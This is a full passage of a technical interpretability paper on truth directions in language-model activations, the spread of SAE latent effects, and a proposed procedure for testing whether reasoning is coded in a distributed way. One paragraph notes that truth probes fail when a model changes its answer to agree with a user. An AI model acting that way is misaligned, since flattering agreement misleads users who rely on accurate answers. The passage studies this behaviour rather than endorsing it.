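where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of statement. The product $\tau p$ is 1 when the claim without the "not" is true, so $t_P$ tracks whether the underlying claim holds. True and false affirmative statements differ along $t_G + t_P$, while negated ones differ along $t_G - t_P$. A classifier that learned only the first of these directions can therefore fail on negated statements, or even reverse them.

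This pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. In Llama 3 8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. The first two principal components explained more than 60 percent of the variance in the topic averages once topic differences were removed, but only about 10 percent of the variance in the original activations. This analysis could not have found a subspace of a hundred dimensions, because it used only averages for true and false statements on six topics. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the two averages for a topic are exact opposites, so the averages for affirmative and negated statements together span at most twelve dimensions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities. They therefore claim only that truth has at least two dimensions,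 and they left interventions to future work.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same reversal in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where a general direction reached 0.954. Vicidomini also compared a linear probe with a single axis computed from differences between matched true and false sentences. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the axis had an AUC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. On a mixture of two harder data sets, the axis had 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model has learned the facts less well or the facts are more varied. But the probe also uses only one direction, so the gap measures how far the axis is from the best direction, not how many dimensions hold the information.

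The best truth direction varies with the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions in the prompt, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and ethics. These probes worked well on each other's data but were close to chance, with AUCs around 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data sets together worked on all of them. By repeatedly removing directions, Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each predicted truth across domains, and others that worked in only one.

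Directions that predicted truth had little effect on the model's answers when used for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. The model may not use the general direction to answer, even though truth can be read from it. But the general direction also combined factual truth with agreeing with users, so a test with only factual questions may have put it at a disadvantage.

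Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tried to measure the number of dimensions directly. They worked with correct and incorrect answers to questions based on common misconceptions. In Qwen2 7B, steering along a probe's direction changed the error rate from 61 to 52 percent between the two extremes, while random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Erasing a single direction reduced detection to chance in all five models tested, but as with LEACE, this would happen for any yes-or-no label. To limit the number of dimensions, they therefore relied on DAS with $k$ from 1 to 32:

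| Model | Best $k$ | AUC at best $k$ | AUC at $k = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. The table shows that a few dimensions are enough, but not that the model uses only those. The scores hardly change with $k$, and the slight decline at 32 dimensions could come from overfitting. The scores are AUCs for detecting correctness, so they don't measure how often the swaps changed the model's answers. The results give no reason to think that truth has a distributed code, but a yes-or-no label would be a poor way to find one.

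### How many output directions one latent moves

Even a single direction in an activation can have complicated effects on the output. Hoang and colleagues studied this in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three SAE designs with about 65,000 latents each. They removed one latent at a time, each in up to 64 contexts, and recorded the change in the logits, the scores the model converts into next-token probabilities. They tested whether each latent's changes shared one direction, lay in a small subspace, or followed some other pattern.

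Of the latents involved in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data to analyse. Only 25 of them, or 0.2 percent, moved the logits in one consistent direction. Another 19 percent had some low-dimensional structure, usually spanning two to eight dimensions. About a quarter had diffuse or high-dimensional effects, and more than half fitted no category. Consistent effects were also rare among latents active throughout tasks such as copying or translating words from the prompt. Of 239 selected latents, three moved the logits in one direction, three had effects in a small subspace, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted no category.

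Hoang and colleagues suggest that much of this variety arises because the correct answer differs between prompts. A latent that helps the model copy a word should support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so removing it lowers different logits each time. At layer 12, however, the intervention always changes the activation along the same line, the latent's atom. Later layers turn this one-dimensional change into different effects in different contexts. A property can therefore have a sparse code in one layer and still affect many output directions. Hoang and colleagues propose repeating the measurement in successive layers, which would show where the effects begin to spread.

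## A full test for one property, from controls to verdict

Multi-step reasoning is a good property for trying these tests together because Ma and colleagues have already shown in detail how SAE latents fail to capture it. Their experiments don't show why the latents fail, so a full test has to distinguish distributed coding from the other possible reasons.

### How the candidate latents failed

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. It should be much more active on text that involves reasoning than on other text. Phrases that merely accompany reasoning, such as "therefore", should not activate it by themselves. It should stay active when someone rewords the reasoning but keeps the logic.

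They looked for such latents in six open language models. The reasoning texts came from two collections of worked solutions, one to hard mathematics problems and one to general questions, and the comparison texts from a collection of web text. They cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest value in it. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between a latent's average highest values on the two kinds of text, divided by the standard deviation, and usually kept the top 100 as candidates.

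Next, they inserted a few of each candidate's most activating tokens or phrases into the web texts, for example three tokens in a text of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting them and used the result from whichever had the largest effect. In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and data set, the insertions raised the activity of 45 to 90 percent of the candidates by a $d$ of at least 0.2. Across all 22 configurations, which add three models and two other ways of ranking latents, the range was 43 to 96 percent.

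A $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect. If a latent's values followed a bell curve, the average text with insertions would activate it more strongly than 58 percent of the texts without them. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the share of candidates that met it fell to between 23 and 66 percent in the main configurations, and to 8 percent or less in the two Gemma 2 models. Individual tokens therefore explain many of the candidates well, but far from all.

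For the remaining candidates, Ma and colleagues used a language model (Gemini 3 Pro) to generate hypotheses about what each latent responded to and to write counterexamples. These included texts that should activate the latent despite containing no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. None of the 248 latents tested this way in the main configurations met the criteria. One latent was active on hiking directions phrased like a plan. Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", even in instructions for packing china.

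The search could stop after three successful counterexamples of each kind, out of at most 50 attempts. Most of the rejected latents must have failed often, because three quarters of the tallied searches ended within ten attempts of each kind. A latent that was wrong on only a tenth of the attempts would produce three false alarms that quickly just 7 percent of the time. The criterion seems strict for longer searches, since the same latent would produce three false alarms in 50 attempts with a probability of 89 percent.

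The paraphrases are a weaker part of the test. One that failed to activate a latent includes a remark that powers of ten make multiplication simpler, but no calculation, so it arguably contains no reasoning to detect. The steering experiment gives little evidence for or against the latents detecting reasoning. Amplifying the top three candidates in Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy on a four-option science test from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. Two of these scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests the intervention disrupted the model's answers in general.

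### Why the failure does not identify the code

Distributed coding would explain these results, since an $\ell_1$ penalty tends to keep a concentrated cue and drop information spread over many dimensions. But the way candidates were selected also favours cues. Worked solutions differ from web text in topic, tone and vocabulary, so a latent for "let me" can easily outrank a genuine reasoning latent. Most of the SAEs had only 16,384 latents and may never have learned rarer features. A text of 64 tokens may also be too short to contain more than one step of an argument.

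Another possible cause is that an ordinary SAE encodes each token separately. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. After they removed the usual cues, one of these SAEs detected 66 percent of the passages in which a text abandons one plan and tries another, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5 percent.

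Averaging helps because variation between tokens partly cancels. If this variation is independent across tokens, averaging 64 tokens reduces it to an eighth, while anything constant across the passage keeps its strength. The result suggests that at least part of the failure comes from the unit that the SAE encodes. It does not show that reasoning has a sparse basis, because backtracking is only one part of reasoning, and a yes-or-no question about it could have a readout direction even in a round cloud.

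Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out information spread over many latents or stored nonlinearly. They tested individual latents, so they did not establish whether the whole activation contains information about reasoning that persists when the wording changes. A full test would first answer that question, then compare codes using planted controls, random networks, probe curves, dictionaries of different sizes, interventions and the shape of the activations.

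### Texts and labels

The texts should vary reasoning independently of its usual cues, such as "first" and "therefore". "Three boxes of four pens make twelve, and with five sold, seven are left" contains two steps of reasoning without these cues. Other texts should include the cues but no inference, as in "First, open the box, and therefore wait for the kettle." If all four combinations of reasoning and cues have equal numbers of texts, a probe that detects only the cues is right half the time.

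Deleting the obvious cue words is not enough. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta et al., 2026) compared high-scoring and low-scoring solutions written by a language model. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, and removing digits and answer formatting lowered this only to 0.83. Length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed answer alone gave an average AUC of 0.70, although this varied a lot between test splits. Before anyone trains a probe on activations, a word-count classifier should perform near chance on the new texts. Several people and models should write the paraphrases, with one writer's texts held back for testing, and independent readers should check that the reasoning is still there.

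One direction is enough to read a yes-or-no label, so the texts also need detailed labels, at least one for each dimension the researchers hope to find. These could include the intermediate results, the kind of inference made at each step and the earlier statements that step depends on. The readout directions fitted to these labels then define a candidate subspace for the later tests.

### Planted codes

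To find out whether the procedure can recognise a distributed code, researchers can add artificial codes to real activations and retrain the dictionaries on the result. For each text, the activation $x$ becomes $x + c\,p$, where $c$ sets the strength and $p$ has one of four forms:

- A sparse direction: $p = v$ on a chosen share of the texts and zero on the rest.
- A circle: $p = \cos\theta\,u_1 + \sin\theta\,u_2$, with a different angle $\theta$ for each text.
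- A symmetric subspace: $p$ is Gaussian in $m$ dimensions, with variance $1/m$ in each.
- A sparse set: $p$ lies along one of $m$ perpendicular directions, with a random sign.

The sparse set has the same variances and correlations as the symmetric subspace, so it shows whether a procedure is only detecting a large number of dimensions. All four codes should have the same average energy, and $p$ should stay constant throughout a text, as a property of the whole argument might.

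The SAE should be tested with different numbers of active latents, because this setting can greatly change what it recovers. In a synthetic test by Chen and colleagues, described in the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), an SAE recovered 98.4 percent of the planted features with 20 active latents but only 24.2 percent with 30. Recovery also depends on how often a feature is active. When Korznikov and colleagues gave synthetic features unequal frequencies, SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that SAEs generally cannot recover all features unless these are extremely sparse. Reasoning may be active throughout a solution, so it may not be sparse enough for an SAE to recover. If an SAE misses a planted direction that is active as often as reasoning is, its failure to recover reasoning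 is not evidence of a distributed code.

Real features also depend on each other, so SynthSAEBench, as described in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), includes correlated and hierarchical features. It also measures whether a latent is active on the same inputs as its planted feature. Comparing directions alone would not show this.

Repeated trials with planted codes show how often the procedure is wrong. If it makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is the value of $r$ that solves $(1-r)^n = 0.05$. Twenty trials without a mistake still allow an error rate of 14 percent, and about 60 are needed to bring the limit below 5 percent. But planted codes cannot calibrate the damage curves, because later layers have not learned to use them. Calibrating those curves requires small networks trained to use a known code.

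### A network with random weights

Some apparent structure in activations comes from the text or the architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model explain what activated each latent, then scored how well the explanations identified the activating tokens. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. They fell to about chance when each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

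The latents themselves did differ. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features. In random networks, they mostly still responded to one or a few tokens.

Toy experiments suggest two reasons for the similar scores. First, if the input is a sum of sparse features, multiplying it by a random matrix gives another sum of sparse features, along new directions. Second, a random two-layer network made Gaussian inputs easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues don't establish which effect matters more in transformers, but either could make activations look sparse without learning.

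For the reasoning test, researchers would repeat every step on copies of the network that keep the trained embeddings but have random weights elsewhere. These copies preserve much of the information about which words occurred. If a probe for reasoning works as well on them as on the trained network, the texts probably still contain cues. This control can rule out a result, but it can't show which code the network uses, because a trained network that computes the property should outperform the random copy with any code.

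### From probe curves to damage curves

Researchers would compare how many coordinates the probes need in the candidate subspace under several sets of axes, including random axes, ICA axes and axes from a rotation trained to make the readouts as sparse as possible. If the activations formed a round cloud in 100 dimensions with evenly spread readout directions, the ten best coordinates for each label would again retain only about 44 percent of the variance that the full readout explains. If the subspace instead contained sparse features, ten coordinates along axes that match them could retain nearly all of it.

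If 100 labels have perpendicular readout directions, some rotation gives each label its own axis, even if the cloud of activations is perfectly round. The trained rotation's axes therefore also have to work for labels that weren't used to choose them.

The next step is to train dictionaries of increasing size from several random seeds, on single tokens and on passage averages. With the exponents that Gao and colleagues measured, a dictionary 64 times larger would reduce the error by 15 percent on Gaussian data and 66 percent on GPT-2 activations. More seeds give a more precise estimate of how often an atom recurs, because a recurrence rate $p$ estimated from $N$ other runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a rate near one half, this is about 5 percentage points with the 95 comparison runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and 22 points with five.

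Tests of shape should use only the texts with reasoning. Suppose that texts with and without reasoning form two round clouds, equally common and three standard deviations apart. Along the line between their centres, the combined distribution has two peaks and an excess kurtosis of −0.96, although neither cloud has preferred axes. Different topics can have the same effect, so researchers should also balance or remove them.

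Damage curves require a task in which the model must use an intermediate result that the text does not state. For example, answering "Three boxes hold four pens each, and five pens are sold; how many are left?" requires the unstated number twelve. Replacing the subspace's contents with those from the same question about four boxes should change the answer from seven to eleven. If the text stated "twelve", later layers could read it from there, and the intervention would appear to have no effect. Later layers could also read the result from other positions, so researchers should intervene at every position that could hold it. The tasks should also include other kinds of inference, because arithmetic tests only one kind of reasoning.

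### What each explanation predicts

The table leaves out the planted codes and the random networks, which check the other tests. "Unused noise" means variation that is unrelated to reasoning and doesn't affect the output.

| Explanation | Probes on cue-free texts | Better axes or dictionaries | More latents and new seeds | Shape within reasoning texts | Damage on each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
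| Unlearned sparse features | Linear probes work | A few new atoms are enough | New atoms appear and recur | Heavy tails along certain directions | Steep along the right axes |
| Superposition | Linear probes work, with cross-talk | An overcomplete dictionary beats any rotation | Atoms recur if the encoder is good enough | Weaker tails, along more directions than dimensions | Steep when removing the right atoms |
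| Low-dimensional curve | Several linear readouts locate points roughly | A few dimensions are enough | Atoms cover smaller patches | Many close neighbours | Complete after a few dimensions |
| Distributed subspace | Linear probes work for many labels | No axes do much better than random ones | Atoms change, the span recurs, the error falls slowly | The same bell curve along every direction | Gradual along all axes |
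| Nonlinear code | Linear probes may fail where nonlinear ones work | Rotations don't help; atoms for combinations may | Short codes become learnable, long ones do not | Coordinates depend on each other | Sometimes complete after one removal |
| Unused noise | All probes fail | No improvement | May look like a distributed subspace | May look like a distributed subspace | None |

Four pairs of explanations need more than one test to separate them:

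| Pair | Why one test is not enough | Tests to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned features and superposition | Both predict sparse structure that an SAE has missed, and unlearned features may themselves be in superposition | A larger dictionary, and a better encoder for the existing atoms |
| Superposition and a distributed subspace | Many active features add up to a nearly Gaussian cloud | Shape, dictionaries and damage curves, compared with planted sparse sets |
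| A curve and a distributed subspace | A winding curve can span many dimensions, and noise can hide its close neighbours | Distances between texts that differ in one respect, and swaps along the curve |
| A nonlinear code and unused noise | Linear probes may fail on both, and a powerful probe may compute the property itself | Nonlinear probes in trained and random networks, and swaps of the subspace |

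Superposition and a distributed subspace are the hardest pair to separate. Suppose that 10,000 independent features share 100 dimensions, and that each is active on one percent of inputs with the value 1 or −1. If $M$ is the number of features, $m$ the number of dimensions and $\kappa = 97$ the excess kurtosis of each feature, the excess kurtosis along a feature's own direction is about

$$\kappa\,\frac{1 + 3M/m^2}{(1 + M/m)^2} \approx 0.038$$

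Along a random direction, the earlier formula gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.029. With 100,000 texts, the standard error of a kurtosis estimate is about $\sqrt{24/100{,}000}$, or 0.015. Even a researcher who knew the feature directions could not reliably distinguish them from random ones. But with 100 features active at a time, as in this example, the cross-talk in a simple inner-product readout is about as strong as the feature itself. Later layers could not read the features separately this way either, so treating the subspace as distributed would lose little.

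### Criteria for a verdict

Researchers should fix the criteria before they examine the real activations, using the planted codes to set the margins. The distributed reading would be confirmed, for one model and one layer, if all of the following held:

1. On new texts without cues, probes on the whole activation predict the detailed labels better than a classifier on the words does, and better than probes on the random networks do.
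2. The candidate subspace has at least a number of dimensions chosen in advance, such as 100. Swapping its contents reproduces most of the effect of swapping the whole activation, and swapping everything else has little effect.
3. No rotation or dictionary describes new texts and labels more briefly than it would if the subspace were a planted Gaussian cloud of the same size.
4. Atoms in the subspace change between seeds while their span recurs, and larger dictionaries reduce the error no faster than they do for the planted cloud.
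5. Within the reasoning texts, no direction departs further from a bell curve than the most extreme direction of the planted cloud, and neighbouring points are no closer together.
6. On individual inputs, damage increases gradually even along the most harmful axes that the researchers can find.

The procedure must also have classified the planted sparse sets correctly. Otherwise, a result that meets all six conditions could come from sparse features that the tests cannot detect.

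A single good dictionary would refute the distributed reading. Its atoms would have to recur across seeds, describe new texts with only a few active at a time, and respond to reasoning even when the cues are absent, but not to the cues alone. Together, they would also have to account for most of the effect of swapping the subspace. A low-dimensional curve or a nonlinear code that met the corresponding tests would also refute it.

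"A few" needs a limit, because even an arbitrary dictionary can partly describe a round cloud. The earlier formula, $\text{FVU} \approx N^{-2K/m}$, implies that five active atoms from an ideal dictionary of 16,384 explain about 62 percent of a round cloud in 100 dimensions. If five atoms explained 90 percent of the candidate subspace on new texts, that would be strong evidence against a round cloud, but needing twelve would not be. Results that meet neither set of criteria should count as undecided. They could point to a mixture, in which case researchers could remove the sparse directions they found and retest the rest.

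A verdict that a sparse description exists is more final than a verdict that none does, because researchers can produce a sparse description but cannot check every possible dictionary. Training may fail to find a dictionary that exists, and the trials with planted codes measure this risk only for codes like the planted ones. A meaningful dictionary may also be larger than any the researchers can train, for example if it needs an atom for every bound pair of object and role.

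A report of a negative result should therefore give the size of the largest dictionary tested, the number of active atoms, the amount of training data and the weakest planted code that the same search could find. The result would set a lower limit on the size or complexity of any remaining sparse description, but only for the kinds of code that the search could detect.
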